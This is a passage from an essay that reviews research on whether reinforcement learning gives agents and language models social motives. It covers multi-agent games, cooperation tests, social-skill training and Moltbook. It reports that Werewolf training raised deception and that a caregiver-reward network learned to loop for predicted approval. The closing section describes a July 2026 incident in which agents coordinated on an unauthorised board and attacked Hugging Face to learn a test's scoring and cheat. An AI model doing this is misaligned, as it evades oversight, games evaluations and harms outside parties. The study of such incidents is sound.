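The other solution was to give all five players in a game the same reward network and select these networks by the group's total score. The policy networks still competed on individual scores. These agents did about as well as agents with a hand-written penalty for unequal rewards, even with random partners. In Clean Up, the evolved reward network was simple, and the researchers interpret it as making other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. Harvest seemed to require a more complicated network, perhaps because agents also had to stop one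 another from taking too many apples.

An agent that is rewarded when others are rewarded has a social motive, at least within the game. The researchers did not write that motive into the reward function, but they supplied nearly everything needed to produce it. They gave the network perfectly accurate information about other players' rewards, and either sorted the agents by cooperativeness or selected for the good of the group. A developer with no interest in cooperation might use evolution to tune a training run, but would be unlikely to make these other choices. So the result supports the narrow claim more than it undermines it, because social surroundings and selection were not enough by themselves. Similarly, the breeders who selected foxes for tameness chose directly for the quality they wanted.

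Wang and colleagues do not report what happens if they remove the evolved reward and let the agents keep learning. In a game like Clean Up, the cleaning would probably disappear, since agents rewarded only for apples did not clean.

### Rewarding influence

Another approach is to reward a social relationship that does not directly involve anyone's welfare. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an agent extra reward when its actions change what another agent does. The program calculates this reward by comparing the other agent's likely next move with what it would have been, on average, if the first agent had acted differently.

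Suppose a purple agent moves half the time, and a yellow agent goes up with probability 0.9 if the purple agent moves and 0.1 if it stays still. Overall, the yellow agent goes up with probability 0.5. When the purple agent moves, the yellow agent's probabilities differ from the overall ones by about 0.53 bits, measured by KL divergence. The purple agent gets an extra reward proportional to this number, which would be zero if the yellow agent ignored what the purple agent did.

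The extra reward for influencing other agents increased the group's total score in both Clean Up and Harvest. In one run of Clean Up, the influencing agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could infer from its movements that there was an apple they could not see. When agents could also send each other messages, those with a reward for influential messages again did better for most of training. In Clean Up, messages worked best when the part of the network that chose them was rewarded only for influence.

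A reward for influencing other agents is deliberately social, but it isn't a reward for concern about them. The paper notes that an agent may be able to influence others without cooperating, for example by getting in their way. According to the paper, messages avoid this problem because the listener can ignore any that don't help it. That makes useful messages more likely, but the sender is still rewarded for affecting the listener, not for the listener's success.

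The agents received the influence reward throughout training, and its weight increased over time. They therefore achieved their higher scores while being rewarded for influence, so the scores don't show whether the signalling would continue without that reward.

### Behaviour after the reward stops

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tested what happens when a social reward ends. They compare an RL agent to a child who learns from a caregiver's approval and must later manage alone. The agent moved around a small grid with obstacles. It received 0.4 points from a simulated caregiver whenever it reached a green square and lost 0.045 points for each step forward. After 6,000 episodes, the researchers removed the caregiver, but the agent kept learning.

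Without the caregiver, an ordinary RL agent soon stopped going to the square. When the square was four steps away, the trip had earned the agent a net 0.22 points (0.4 − 0.18). Now it lost 0.18 points, so the agent did better by staying where it was.

The researchers then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the agent's action. After the caregiver left, the agent received the predicted reward instead. It kept going to the green square as reliably as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning. After training with one obstacle, it learned to cope with five about as well as an agent that still received the caregiver's real rewards.

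In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a different player reached the green square. The agent could pick up and move a boulder that blocked that player's way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that their model internalised this helpful behaviour too.

Their second network partly resembles Byrnes's account of pride, since it rewards the agent with the predicted approval of someone who is absent. But it also shows the problem he worries about. When the researchers trained it on only a twelfth of the data, its predictions were unreliable, and the agent learned to move in loops that earned more and more predicted approval while reaching the green square less often. Even the well-trained network based its predictions only on the agent's situation and action. If the caregiver had never noticed a certain kind of cheating, the network would have had no data from which to learn to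 predict disapproval of it.

The experiment also began with what, under the narrow claim, developers must supply. The agent valued the caregiver's reward from the start, and the researchers built the network that replaced that reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner argue that people must learn much of what they value, because cultures differ so widely, but they accept that this learning requires some inborn motivation and machinery. Their results show how a social value can outlast the person who taught it, but they don't show an agent becoming responsive to approval without design.

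| Source | What the researchers added | Did the behaviour last without outside reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Information about others' rewards, plus sorting by cooperativeness or selection by group score | Not reported |
| *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* | A reward for changing what others do | The influence reward stayed on during learning |
| Rong and Kleiman-Weiner | A caregiver, and a network that predicts the caregiver's rewards | Yes with the network, no without it |

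### Telling a motive from a strategy

Behaviour that continues after the reward stops can have several explanations. If developers stop training a network, its connections no longer change, so it may go on helping out of habit. If they keep training it without the reward, it may lose even a tendency that had been a real motive. The caregiver experiment shows that the ordinary agent's reward came from outside, but not what motivated the agent before the caregiver left.

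A better test would use an agent that has finished training but can still adapt through its memory, like the agents of Weis and colleagues. The experimenter would let it discover that the other player can no longer repay or punish it. An agent that helps strategically should then stop. To rule out habit, the experimenter would also change the kind of help required. An agent that has only ever moved boulders might now have to find the other player a key. If it helps from habit, it will keep looking for boulders, but if it cares whether the other player succeeds, it has a reason to find the key.

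How much an agent will give up to help another is also informative. If it values the other's gains at a quarter of its own, it should give up 1 unit when the other gains more than 4, and 2 units when the other gains more than 8. A purely strategic agent that expects nothing back should give up nothing, however much the other would gain. An agent acting from habit might give up a fixed amount whether or not the help was useful. Sacrifices that rise and fall with the benefit to the other, in situations the agent never encountered in training, would be good evidence of concern.

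An agent that helps another in distress could still be seeking only its own relief. Byrnes observes that someone who finds another person's distress painful can relieve the feeling by helping or by shutting the person out. He compares this to a park visitor who might pick up one piece of litter but would walk away from a dumpster's worth. An experimenter could test for this by giving the agent an easy way to stop seeing the other's distress. If the agent takes it and leaves the other to suffer, it wanted relief for itself.

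A wish for approval would need a different test, because pride can keep people helping when nobody is watching. The experimenter could change what the agent's admirers approve of. If they start to approve of cruelty and the agent becomes cruel, its motive was approval. That motive would still be social, but it would offer little protection to anyone the admirers disliked.

These tests are practical for small networks in simple games. They are less reliable for an agent that can recognise a test, since a strategic agent may give up reward to help another if it expects to benefit from looking kind. Researchers would then also need to examine the agent's internal workings. Mon-Williams and colleagues could read a partner's speed from an agent's memory, but finding out whether an agent values its partner's welfare is harder, because an agent may represent that welfare accurately just to exploit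 the partner.

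## Language models: human text and what reinforcement learning does to it

Most of the agents described so far started with random connections, so their social behaviour had to come from the game, the reward or the other players. But a language model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing before RL begins. People apologise, bargain, teach, flatter and threaten in that writing, and a model that predicts such passages well can also produce them.

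This is a serious problem for the broad claim, because developers would pretrain on text even if they had no interest in social behaviour. But RL comes after pretraining, and a defender of the claim can still argue that RL adds no social behaviour, or that it weakens what the model learned from text.

### How text becomes behaviour

A program generates text from a pretrained model by picking each word according to the probabilities the model has learned, so the model's prediction of what a person would write becomes its own action. Byrnes points out in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that brains cannot do this. A brain predicts a friend's next words as sounds, and it has no simple way to turn those sounds into the commands to the throat muscles that speaking requires.

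A language model can also imitate people without admiring them. It can write a kind reply simply because a kind reply is likely at that point in the text.

RL then changes the probabilities. With the usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the pretrained model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model answers maths questions politely 80 per cent of the time and curtly 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of answer earn the same reward, the proportions stay the same. If curt answers earn 0.1 more and β is 0.05, their weight relative to polite answers grows by a factor of about 7.4, and their share rises to 65 per cent.

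In this idealised case, RL preserves any habit from human text that does not affect reward, and can quickly reverse one that slightly lowers it. Real networks follow this pattern less closely, because training that changes one kind of answer can also change others.

### Whether more RL would dilute it

Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. He expects the kindness that comes with imitation to fade if models ever learn mainly from their own results. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find that they have invented new sciences, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC.

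Byrnes argues that the models in the box would need to test new ideas against some objective to decide which to keep, because their errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. He thinks they would also have to store what they learn in their connections, since he doubts that a model could work with centuries of new knowledge held only in its memory of the current text. Each century, the models would train on more material selected by the objective. If every century added as much training as the original pretraining, human text would make up half of the total after one century and a tenth after nine. By then, Byrnes writes, the niceness from pretraining would have been "diluted away".

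He doubts that language models could make such progress at all, and expects a different kind of AI to make it first. His prediction is therefore about a process nobody has run yet, and current models can provide only indirect evidence.

One reader of the essay replied that RL might build on what a model learns from imitating people, so that it could learn to plan while keeping roughly human goals. Another suggested that developers could continue character training, which aims to give a model a stable and decent personality, throughout the process. If it made up a twentieth of each century's training, its share of the total would not shrink over time. The same reader noted that people often reinforce their values by interpreting new experiences through them, and that a model might check its own learning in a similar way. He thought models trained like this were more likely than not to stay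 nice, though he was less confident about superintelligence.

Continued character training is deliberate design, so this suggestion is compatible with the narrow claim that someone has to supply concern for others. The suggestion that RL builds on the human base challenges that claim more directly, since it requires no further effort. Both sides also rely too much on the proportions of training data. How often considerate behaviour reduces a model's reward matters more. In the example of polite and curt answers, a small difference in reward overturned a large initial advantage, but with equal rewards the mix of answers would have stayed the same however long training continued.

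### Dialogue inside a model's reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that developers train with RL to write a chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that these chains often read like a conversation between several people. They concluded that RL produced this social structure without anyone asking for it.

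The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Each comparison model is an instruction-tuned model from the same family, which has learned to follow requests but has not had the same training in long reasoning.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read every chain and counted four conversational behaviours:

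- asking a question and then answering it
- shifting to a different idea or approach
- setting two views against each other, as in "Wait, that can't be right"
- reconciling views that had conflicted

The judge's counts of the four behaviours agreed reasonably well with a human reader's, with scores for each behaviour between 0.63 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Reasoning models write longer chains, which give any behaviour more chances to appear, so Kim and colleagues adjusted for length and compared the models on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1 was still 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer a question, 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile views. The same three differences were larger between QwQ-32B and its counterpart, at 45.9, 37.8 and 34.4 points, and QwQ-32B was also 29.3 points more likely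 to set views against each other.

The instruction-tuned models showed little of this behaviour at any size from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, so scale alone did not produce it.

The judge also looked for roles from the sociologist Robert Bales's account of small groups, such as asking for opinions, agreeing, and showing tension. The instruction-tuned models mostly gave information and opinions. The reasoning models also asked for them, and expressed agreement and disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 did this mostly on hard problems, such as graduate-level science, and did little of it on simple logic problems.

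In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire. Its chain of thought contained a suggestion to add "deep-seated", an objection that the original contained no such idea, and then an argument over the choice of verb. The judge identified seven voices in this passage, including one that suggested alternatives and one that defended the original meaning.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the judge could separate voices in 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86). It assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. This shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but it could still find separate speakers where there are none.

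### Rewarding only the right answer

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of RL, because each reasoning model's counterpart is a sibling with different training rather than the same model before RL. Kim and colleagues therefore ran their own RL on Qwen-2.5-3B, a small pretrained model with no instruction tuning. Its task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The reward was

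0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

and the format part only required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. Questions followed by answers became more frequent, as did conflicts between views. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer attempts. At step 40 the model worked through combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing "we", remarking that it had again had no luck, and suggesting negative numbers. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the supposed voices competed more than they cooperated.

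In a further experiment, the researchers first trained copies of the model on worked solutions to the same problems, written either as dialogues between several characters or as monologues, and then applied the same RL to both. After 40 steps, the models trained on dialogues solved about 38 per cent of problems and those trained on monologues solved 28 per cent. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40 per cent for dialogues and about 18 per cent for monologues. The original Qwen model, which had not been trained on either kind of example, eventually caught up with the version trained on dialogues.

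The reward was not based on conversation, and a developer who cared only about arithmetic could have chosen it. If these chains of thought are social behaviour, the experiment is a clear case of RL increasing such behaviour without deliberate design.

### Social behaviour or a useful style

A model doing arithmetic has no other agent to respond to. One network writes every voice with access to everything written so far, and all the voices share one reward, so no voice can deceive another or refuse to cooperate. The behaviour therefore doesn't belong to any of the four kinds, although a model might use the same skill when arguing with a real partner.

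The researchers' categories also include many things people do alone. A student who writes "no, that's wrong" in the margin is correcting a mistake, but the judge would count this as a conflict of perspectives. Much of the increase could therefore come from the model checking its work more often, using phrases it learned from human text.

Kim and colleagues argue that the conversation helps the model reason. They separated the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 into thousands of features, and found one that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. Strengthening this feature raised accuracy on Countdown from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

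This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but it may do so by prompting the model to stop and check. Strengthening the feature also made the model verify results, abandon failed attempts and set smaller goals. Surprise may also help much more than conversation in general, because strengthening randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones.

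The comparison of dialogues with monologues has a similar weakness. The monologues went fairly directly to the answer, whereas a dialogue gives its characters reasons to propose bad ideas and reject them. To test whether dialogue helps because it has several characters or because it includes more mistakes and corrections, researchers could train a model on monologues with just as many of both. If dialogue still did better, the presence of several characters would matter in itself.

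Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. They note that some theories treat human thought as conversation that a person has learned to carry on alone. According to these theories, a child talks to others before talking to itself. The small Qwen model instead learned a form of conversation from text, and RL then strengthened it where it helped with arithmetic. The experiment shows RL building on human text, as Byrnes's critics expect, but RL kept a method of solving problems rather than concern for anyone.

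### Training for payoff

RL can also make a model less cooperative. Jiao and colleagues made a language model more selfish by rewarding its payoff in a prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model also became more selfish in the Dictator Game, and more selfish or individualistic on two measures from psychology. One was Social Value Orientation, which measures how people weigh their own gains against someone else's, and the other was a questionnaire about narcissism.

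This experiment compared the same model before and after RL, so the change must come from the training. The questionnaire is weaker evidence than the games because it records only how the model describes itself. The opponent also matters, because cooperating can be in the model's own interest when the opponent retaliates. The result therefore does not show that RL makes models selfish regardless of what it rewards.

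The selfishness may have spread to other tasks because human text contains both generous and selfish people, and training made the model more likely to write like the selfish ones. This would be quicker than the gradual dilution Byrnes describes, because the model would already have learned selfishness from human text.

### Cooperation and reasoning

Most RL on reasoning models rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where there is nobody to exploit. Yet Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning models cooperated less than models without built-in reasoning. They tested models from four companies in single-round games, and each model played each game 100 times.

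| Models, without and with reasoning | Cooperative choices in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given away in the Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 50%, then 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, then 3 | 47%, then 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 49%, then 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100, then 96 | 41%, then 32% |

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by very different amounts across models. Claude still cooperated almost every time with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without it. Other parts of the companies' training probably matter at least as much as reasoning.

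The Dictator Game is more informative about concern for others, because the receiver cannot reward or punish the giver. A purely selfish player would keep everything. Training and reasoning reduced giving in all four reasoning models compared with their counterparts, but the reasoning models still gave away more than a quarter on average. A model might give because it has learned that people usually share in this game, so the result doesn't establish that it values the receiver's gain.

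Some reasoning models also punished unfairness less often. When GPT-4o saw one player treat another badly, it paid to punish the offender 98 times out of 100, compared with 59 for o1. The DeepSeek and Anthropic models showed no consistent pattern across the punishment games.

These differences could arise because RL changed the models, or because thinking at length leads to a different choice. Li and Shirado tested the second possibility by making GPT-4o reason in steps without further training. GPT-4o played a public goods game, in which four players each decide whether to contribute 100 points to a common pot. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share, so a player who contributes gets only 50 of those points back, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent of the time after 15 steps of reasoning.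 Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half.

Much of the fall in cooperation can therefore happen without RL. But GPT-4o wrote the list of steps it had to follow, and in one example the final step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model following that instruction will contribute less. Repeating the test with a final step about the group's interest would be useful.

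Reasoning can reduce cooperation, and so can seeing more past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports results from four social dilemmas with explicit reasoning switched off. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1 per cent of the time when shown one past round and 25.3 per cent when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time, however many rounds it was shown. A model's cooperation in one short game may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will do in a long one.

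### Repeated games with newer models

Defecting in a single-round prisoner's dilemma doesn't necessarily indicate poor social skill, since o1 may have understood the rules better than GPT-4o. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer reasoning models in games of 20 rounds, where cooperating can benefit a player.

In each round, two cooperators got 5 points each and two defectors got 3 each. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator 2. The partner was a program that followed either a generous strategy or an extortionate one. The researchers also told each model whether its partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation, and after each round showed it a picture of the partner's face expressing joy, regret or anger.

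Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners but only 17.7 per cent of the time with extortionate ones, so they could still cooperate but did so selectively. Reputation also influenced them, but only Gemini 3 responded to the faces overall. Older models without built-in reasoning had responded to partners' behaviour, reputation and faces.

The last round came close to testing the models' motives, since the partner could no longer repay or punish them. Against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected, as a purely strategic player would. Claude 4.6 always cooperated, although it could expect to gain 2 points by defecting against a partner who cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation, but its choice with partners who had a bad one depended partly on their expression. Claude's behaviour could reflect concern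 for its partner, but also habit or a rule about fairness.

In another game, cooperating was the best choice whatever the partner did, so even a selfish player should always cooperate. The newer models always did. The older ones, including GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, and often gave matching an uncooperative partner as the reason. This suggests that they were partly following the usual pattern of such stories rather than calculating what each player would gain. The result also makes GPT-4o's generosity in Li and Shirado's experiments weaker evidence of concern for others.

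de Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations differ in more than reasoning. The companies also changed their training data, human feedback, scale and safety training. When the researchers reduced the time the newer models could spend thinking, these models still understood the second game better than the older ones, so thinking time is not the whole explanation.

### Training for social skill

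Developers can also reward social skill directly. Much of this work uses SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment in which two characters talk and each has a private goal. In one scenario, a seller wants more than $172.50 for furniture. A language model then scores each character from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal. The model also scores matters such as the characters' relationship and whether they kept their secrets.

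A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks were useful. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read the finished conversation and estimate each remark's contribution, from 0 to 1. They multiplied this by the conversation's score, so a remark rated 0.5 in a conversation that scored 9 received 4.5. They added similar scores for building a relationship and seeking knowledge, because these helped the model achieve its goal. The design therefore rewards rapport partly as a means to that goal. The researchers acknowledge that a misleading claim can help a negotiator, so a reward for success may encourage such claims.

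Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, tried to assign credit more fairly among a model's remarks. Their method reconstructs a conversation with only some of the remarks, simulates how it might continue, and scores the result. It then averages what each remark adds to the score over every order in which the remarks could be added. For example, with three remarks, the second might add 1.2 points when it is added first (two of the six orders), 0.8 after the first remark alone (one order), 1.0 after the third alone (one order), and 0.6 when it is added last (two orders). Its credit is the average over all six orders, 0.9.

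Feng and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, along with several larger models. The table gives goal scores on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios.

| Model | Talking to a copy of itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no added social training | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| The same model with SOTOPIA-RL | 7.81 | 6.68 |
| The same model with SAVOIR | 7.93 | 7.18 |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 6.97 |
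| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.34 | 6.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 5.86 | 6.20 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 5.69 | 6.65 |
| OpenAI o3-mini (reasoning) | 5.14 | 6.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 5.67 | 6.70 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 5.35 | 6.19 |

Yu and colleagues reported a score of 7.17 for their method on the hard scenarios, higher than the 6.68 that Feng and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o as the partner. By either figure, deliberate training substantially improved a small model. The model already had a respectable score before that training because of human text and general instruction tuning.

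Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently do worse and that social intelligence requires different abilities from analysis. Their results support this more clearly when each model talked to a copy of itself, because all five reasoning models scored below even the untrained Qwen model. With GPT-4o as the partner, all five scored above the untrained Qwen model, and o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning models may push harder for their own goals, which would work better against an accommodating partner than against another hard bargainer. Li and Shirado's results fit this explanation, since o1 earned more than GPT-4o in mixed groups but groups of only o1 earned little.

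DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two reasoning models that Kim and colleagues credit with an inner society, are among the weaker performers here. DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3 with both partners, although its reasoning contained far more conversational behaviour. Conversational reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will converse well with others.

These scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o graded the conversations and also wrote the examples that SAVOIR's training began with, so the trained model may have learned a style that GPT-4o scores highly. Five human experts also rated SAVOIR's replies as more strategic than SOTOPIA-RL's, at 4.06 against 3.41 out of 5, so style is probably not the whole explanation. But the model's skill depended on its partner, since its goal score was nearly 18 per cent lower against Gemini 3 Pro than against Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

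Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, rewarded whole conversations as well as single remarks. Their reward has six parts, including progress towards the goal, sensitivity to the other person and staying in character. It gives more weight to rapport early in a conversation and to the goal in the middle. Training with this reward raised goal achievement across four benchmarks by an average of 9.2 percentage points over the untrained models. The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, improved from 22.0 to 42.4 per cent when its partner was Qwen2.5-7B, and its effect on the relationship changed from harmful to helpful. The best of the trained models reached 50.2 per cent with this partner, below the 57.0 per cent that GPT-5.5 reached without this training.

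### Playing every role

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model through self-play, having it speak for every character in a conversation. In SOTOPIA, each character's reward was its total score from the judge. The trained model improved on these scores, and even more on qualities the researchers had not rewarded separately, such as seeking compromise and expressing empathy.

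The researchers describe these skills as emergent, but the reward already included scores for the relationship and for following social rules, and compromise is an obvious way to raise them. The examples also show that we can infer little about motives from such skills. In one, a character who wants fried chicken offers to take a companion on a healthy diet to a salad bar the next day. The conversation ends before then, so the model benefits from the promise without having to keep it.

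Their second experiment used a simpler reward. In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Each player received 1 point if their side won and 0 if it lost, with a reduction for early elimination. After training, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the werewolves who survived had concealed their identity effectively, compared with 35 per cent of those eliminated. Survivors had also manipulated votes more often (43 per cent against 26 per cent). Because these figures compare survivors with eliminated players, they show that deception was correlated with survival, but not how much training had increased deception. The higher win rate is better evidence that the model's play improved.

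No part of the reward was specifically for lying, persuasion or loyalty to teammates, but the model did not learn them from the reward alone. It had been pretrained on human text, and the researchers trained it on human experts' games before starting RL. They also had GPT-5 withhold credit from remarks that were unnatural, badly formatted or lacking in reasoning. Without these measures, the model collected reward with degenerate text and training collapsed. A developer who only wanted a program that wins at Werewolf could have made all these choices. The result therefore counts against the broad claim as it applies to strategic dealing, but the social skill that RL strengthened included deceiving other players.

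## Groups of language-model agents

SOTOPIA and Werewolf reward models for doing well in a single conversation among a few characters. Developers now also run language models as agents, which act over many steps and may share a network with thousands of others. Small RL agents developed pecking orders and trade in games that researchers had chosen to produce such behaviour. Language models might form group patterns without a special game, since their training text describes many of them.

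### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether language models develop shared conventions. In its naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points, given how its partner behaves, and lists its last five games. It doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a group.

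Groups of 24 agents came to agree on a single name, although they scored points only for matching one partner at a time. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with Llama 2, the least advanced. Groups of up to 200 agreed in a similar number of rounds.

To see how this happens, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two names, Q and M. One Llama model kept its name after a first match 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a first mismatch 97.3 per cent of the time. This rule alone cannot produce agreement, because when one agent plays Q and the other plays M, both switch and the group has as many Qs as before.

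Agreement therefore depends on how agents respond to longer histories. Agents that had failed with Q and then with M chose M 55 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with M and then with Q chose M 85 per cent of the time. Because agents that had failed twice leaned towards M, matches on M became more common, and those matches led other agents to keep choosing it.

The researchers call this a collective bias. In its first game, the same model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third game, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the most likely histories. Testing one agent with no history would not have revealed the preference that determined the group's convention.

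Some conventions were also easy to overturn. The researchers added agents that always used the other name and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name the group had started with. One model's groups abandoned the weaker name without any such agents.

These results are good evidence that group patterns can form without anyone rewarding them. The experiment did reward pairs of agents for matching, but a company would create the same incentive if it penalised mismatched formats between programs that have to exchange files. The agents also needed little social skill, since a simple mathematical model of agents that remember and guess names closely reproduces the results.

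The experiment is weaker evidence about the role of RL, because the models' weights did not change during the game and Ashery and colleagues found similar results in models without any fine-tuning. Pretraining on text may therefore be enough to produce these results.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with topic forums, comments and votes. Nothing on the site requires agents to agree, whereas agents in the naming game had a reason to match each other. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million agents on the site.

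Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* whether taking part in an AI-only society changes the agents. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that results from sustained interaction in such a society, rather than from drift or outside events. To measure it, they converted each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings, so that they could calculate the distance between any two posts.

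One test examined whether agents wrote more of what earned votes. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the most and least popular three, and compared them with its next ten posts. They calculated

net progress = change in distance from unpopular posts − change in distance from popular posts

Agents on Moltbook showed no sign of responding to votes. The researchers measured each agent's net progress towards what the community liked by adding the fall in its average distance from its popular posts to the rise in its distance from its unpopular ones. For example, if the first distance fell from 0.30 to 0.25 and the second rose from 0.30 to 0.33, net progress would be 0.05 + 0.03, or 0.08. The typical value across Moltbook was zero, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

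Commenting had no measurable effect either. The researchers compared up to 20 of an agent's posts from before and after it commented on another agent's post. The agent's posts became no more similar to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. Agents' posts also did not drift towards the site's average content.

No lasting leaders emerged either. Fewer than ten agents stood out as influential on any day, and the group changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions about who the influential users were, the agents did not agree, and some of their answers referred to things that did not exist.

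Li and colleagues conclude that scale and frequent interaction are not enough for socialisation. This is fair for Moltbook in its first weeks, but votes there do not train the agents as RL rewards would. A vote can affect an agent only if the agent's software shows it to the model and the model responds. The study therefore does not show what would happen if developers trained agents on the votes they receive. It also measures the content and wording of posts, so an agent could have learned whom to trust without affecting the results.

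Human instructions make the findings harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, but they suggest that how an agent behaves over time depends on its underlying model or initial prompt. People often write those prompts. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, agents can link their accounts to human operators, and they work as personal assistants and coding tools. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists how the best-connected agents describe themselves. The first agent promotes a culture magazine, and another offers to help agents launch their own crypto tokens.

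Owners' instructions affect the evidence both for and against emergent social behaviour. An agent that founds a religion on Moltbook may be following its owner's instructions, as may one that ignores every vote and reply because it was told to post about streetwear each morning. Researchers could separate the effect of instructions from the model's own tendencies by running their own agents on the site with known prompts, including some with no instructions about what to post.

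Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, see Moltbook as an "embryonic" glimpse of a future in which billions of human and artificial minds interact. They argue that language models carry human social intelligence because they learned from the record of human communication. The Moltbook results do not contradict this, since a model may have social skills that it has little reason to use on the site. But the results do suggest that bringing many socially skilled models together is not enough to produce a society.

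### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart organised themselves on a large scale. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the incident.

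OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. Many of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test. Some agents found a way to exchange messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main aim of the attack was to find out how the test scored their work, so that they could cheat on it.

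About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model". The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

**Division of work.** Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had sent more than a thousand messages. One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that originated with this coordinator.

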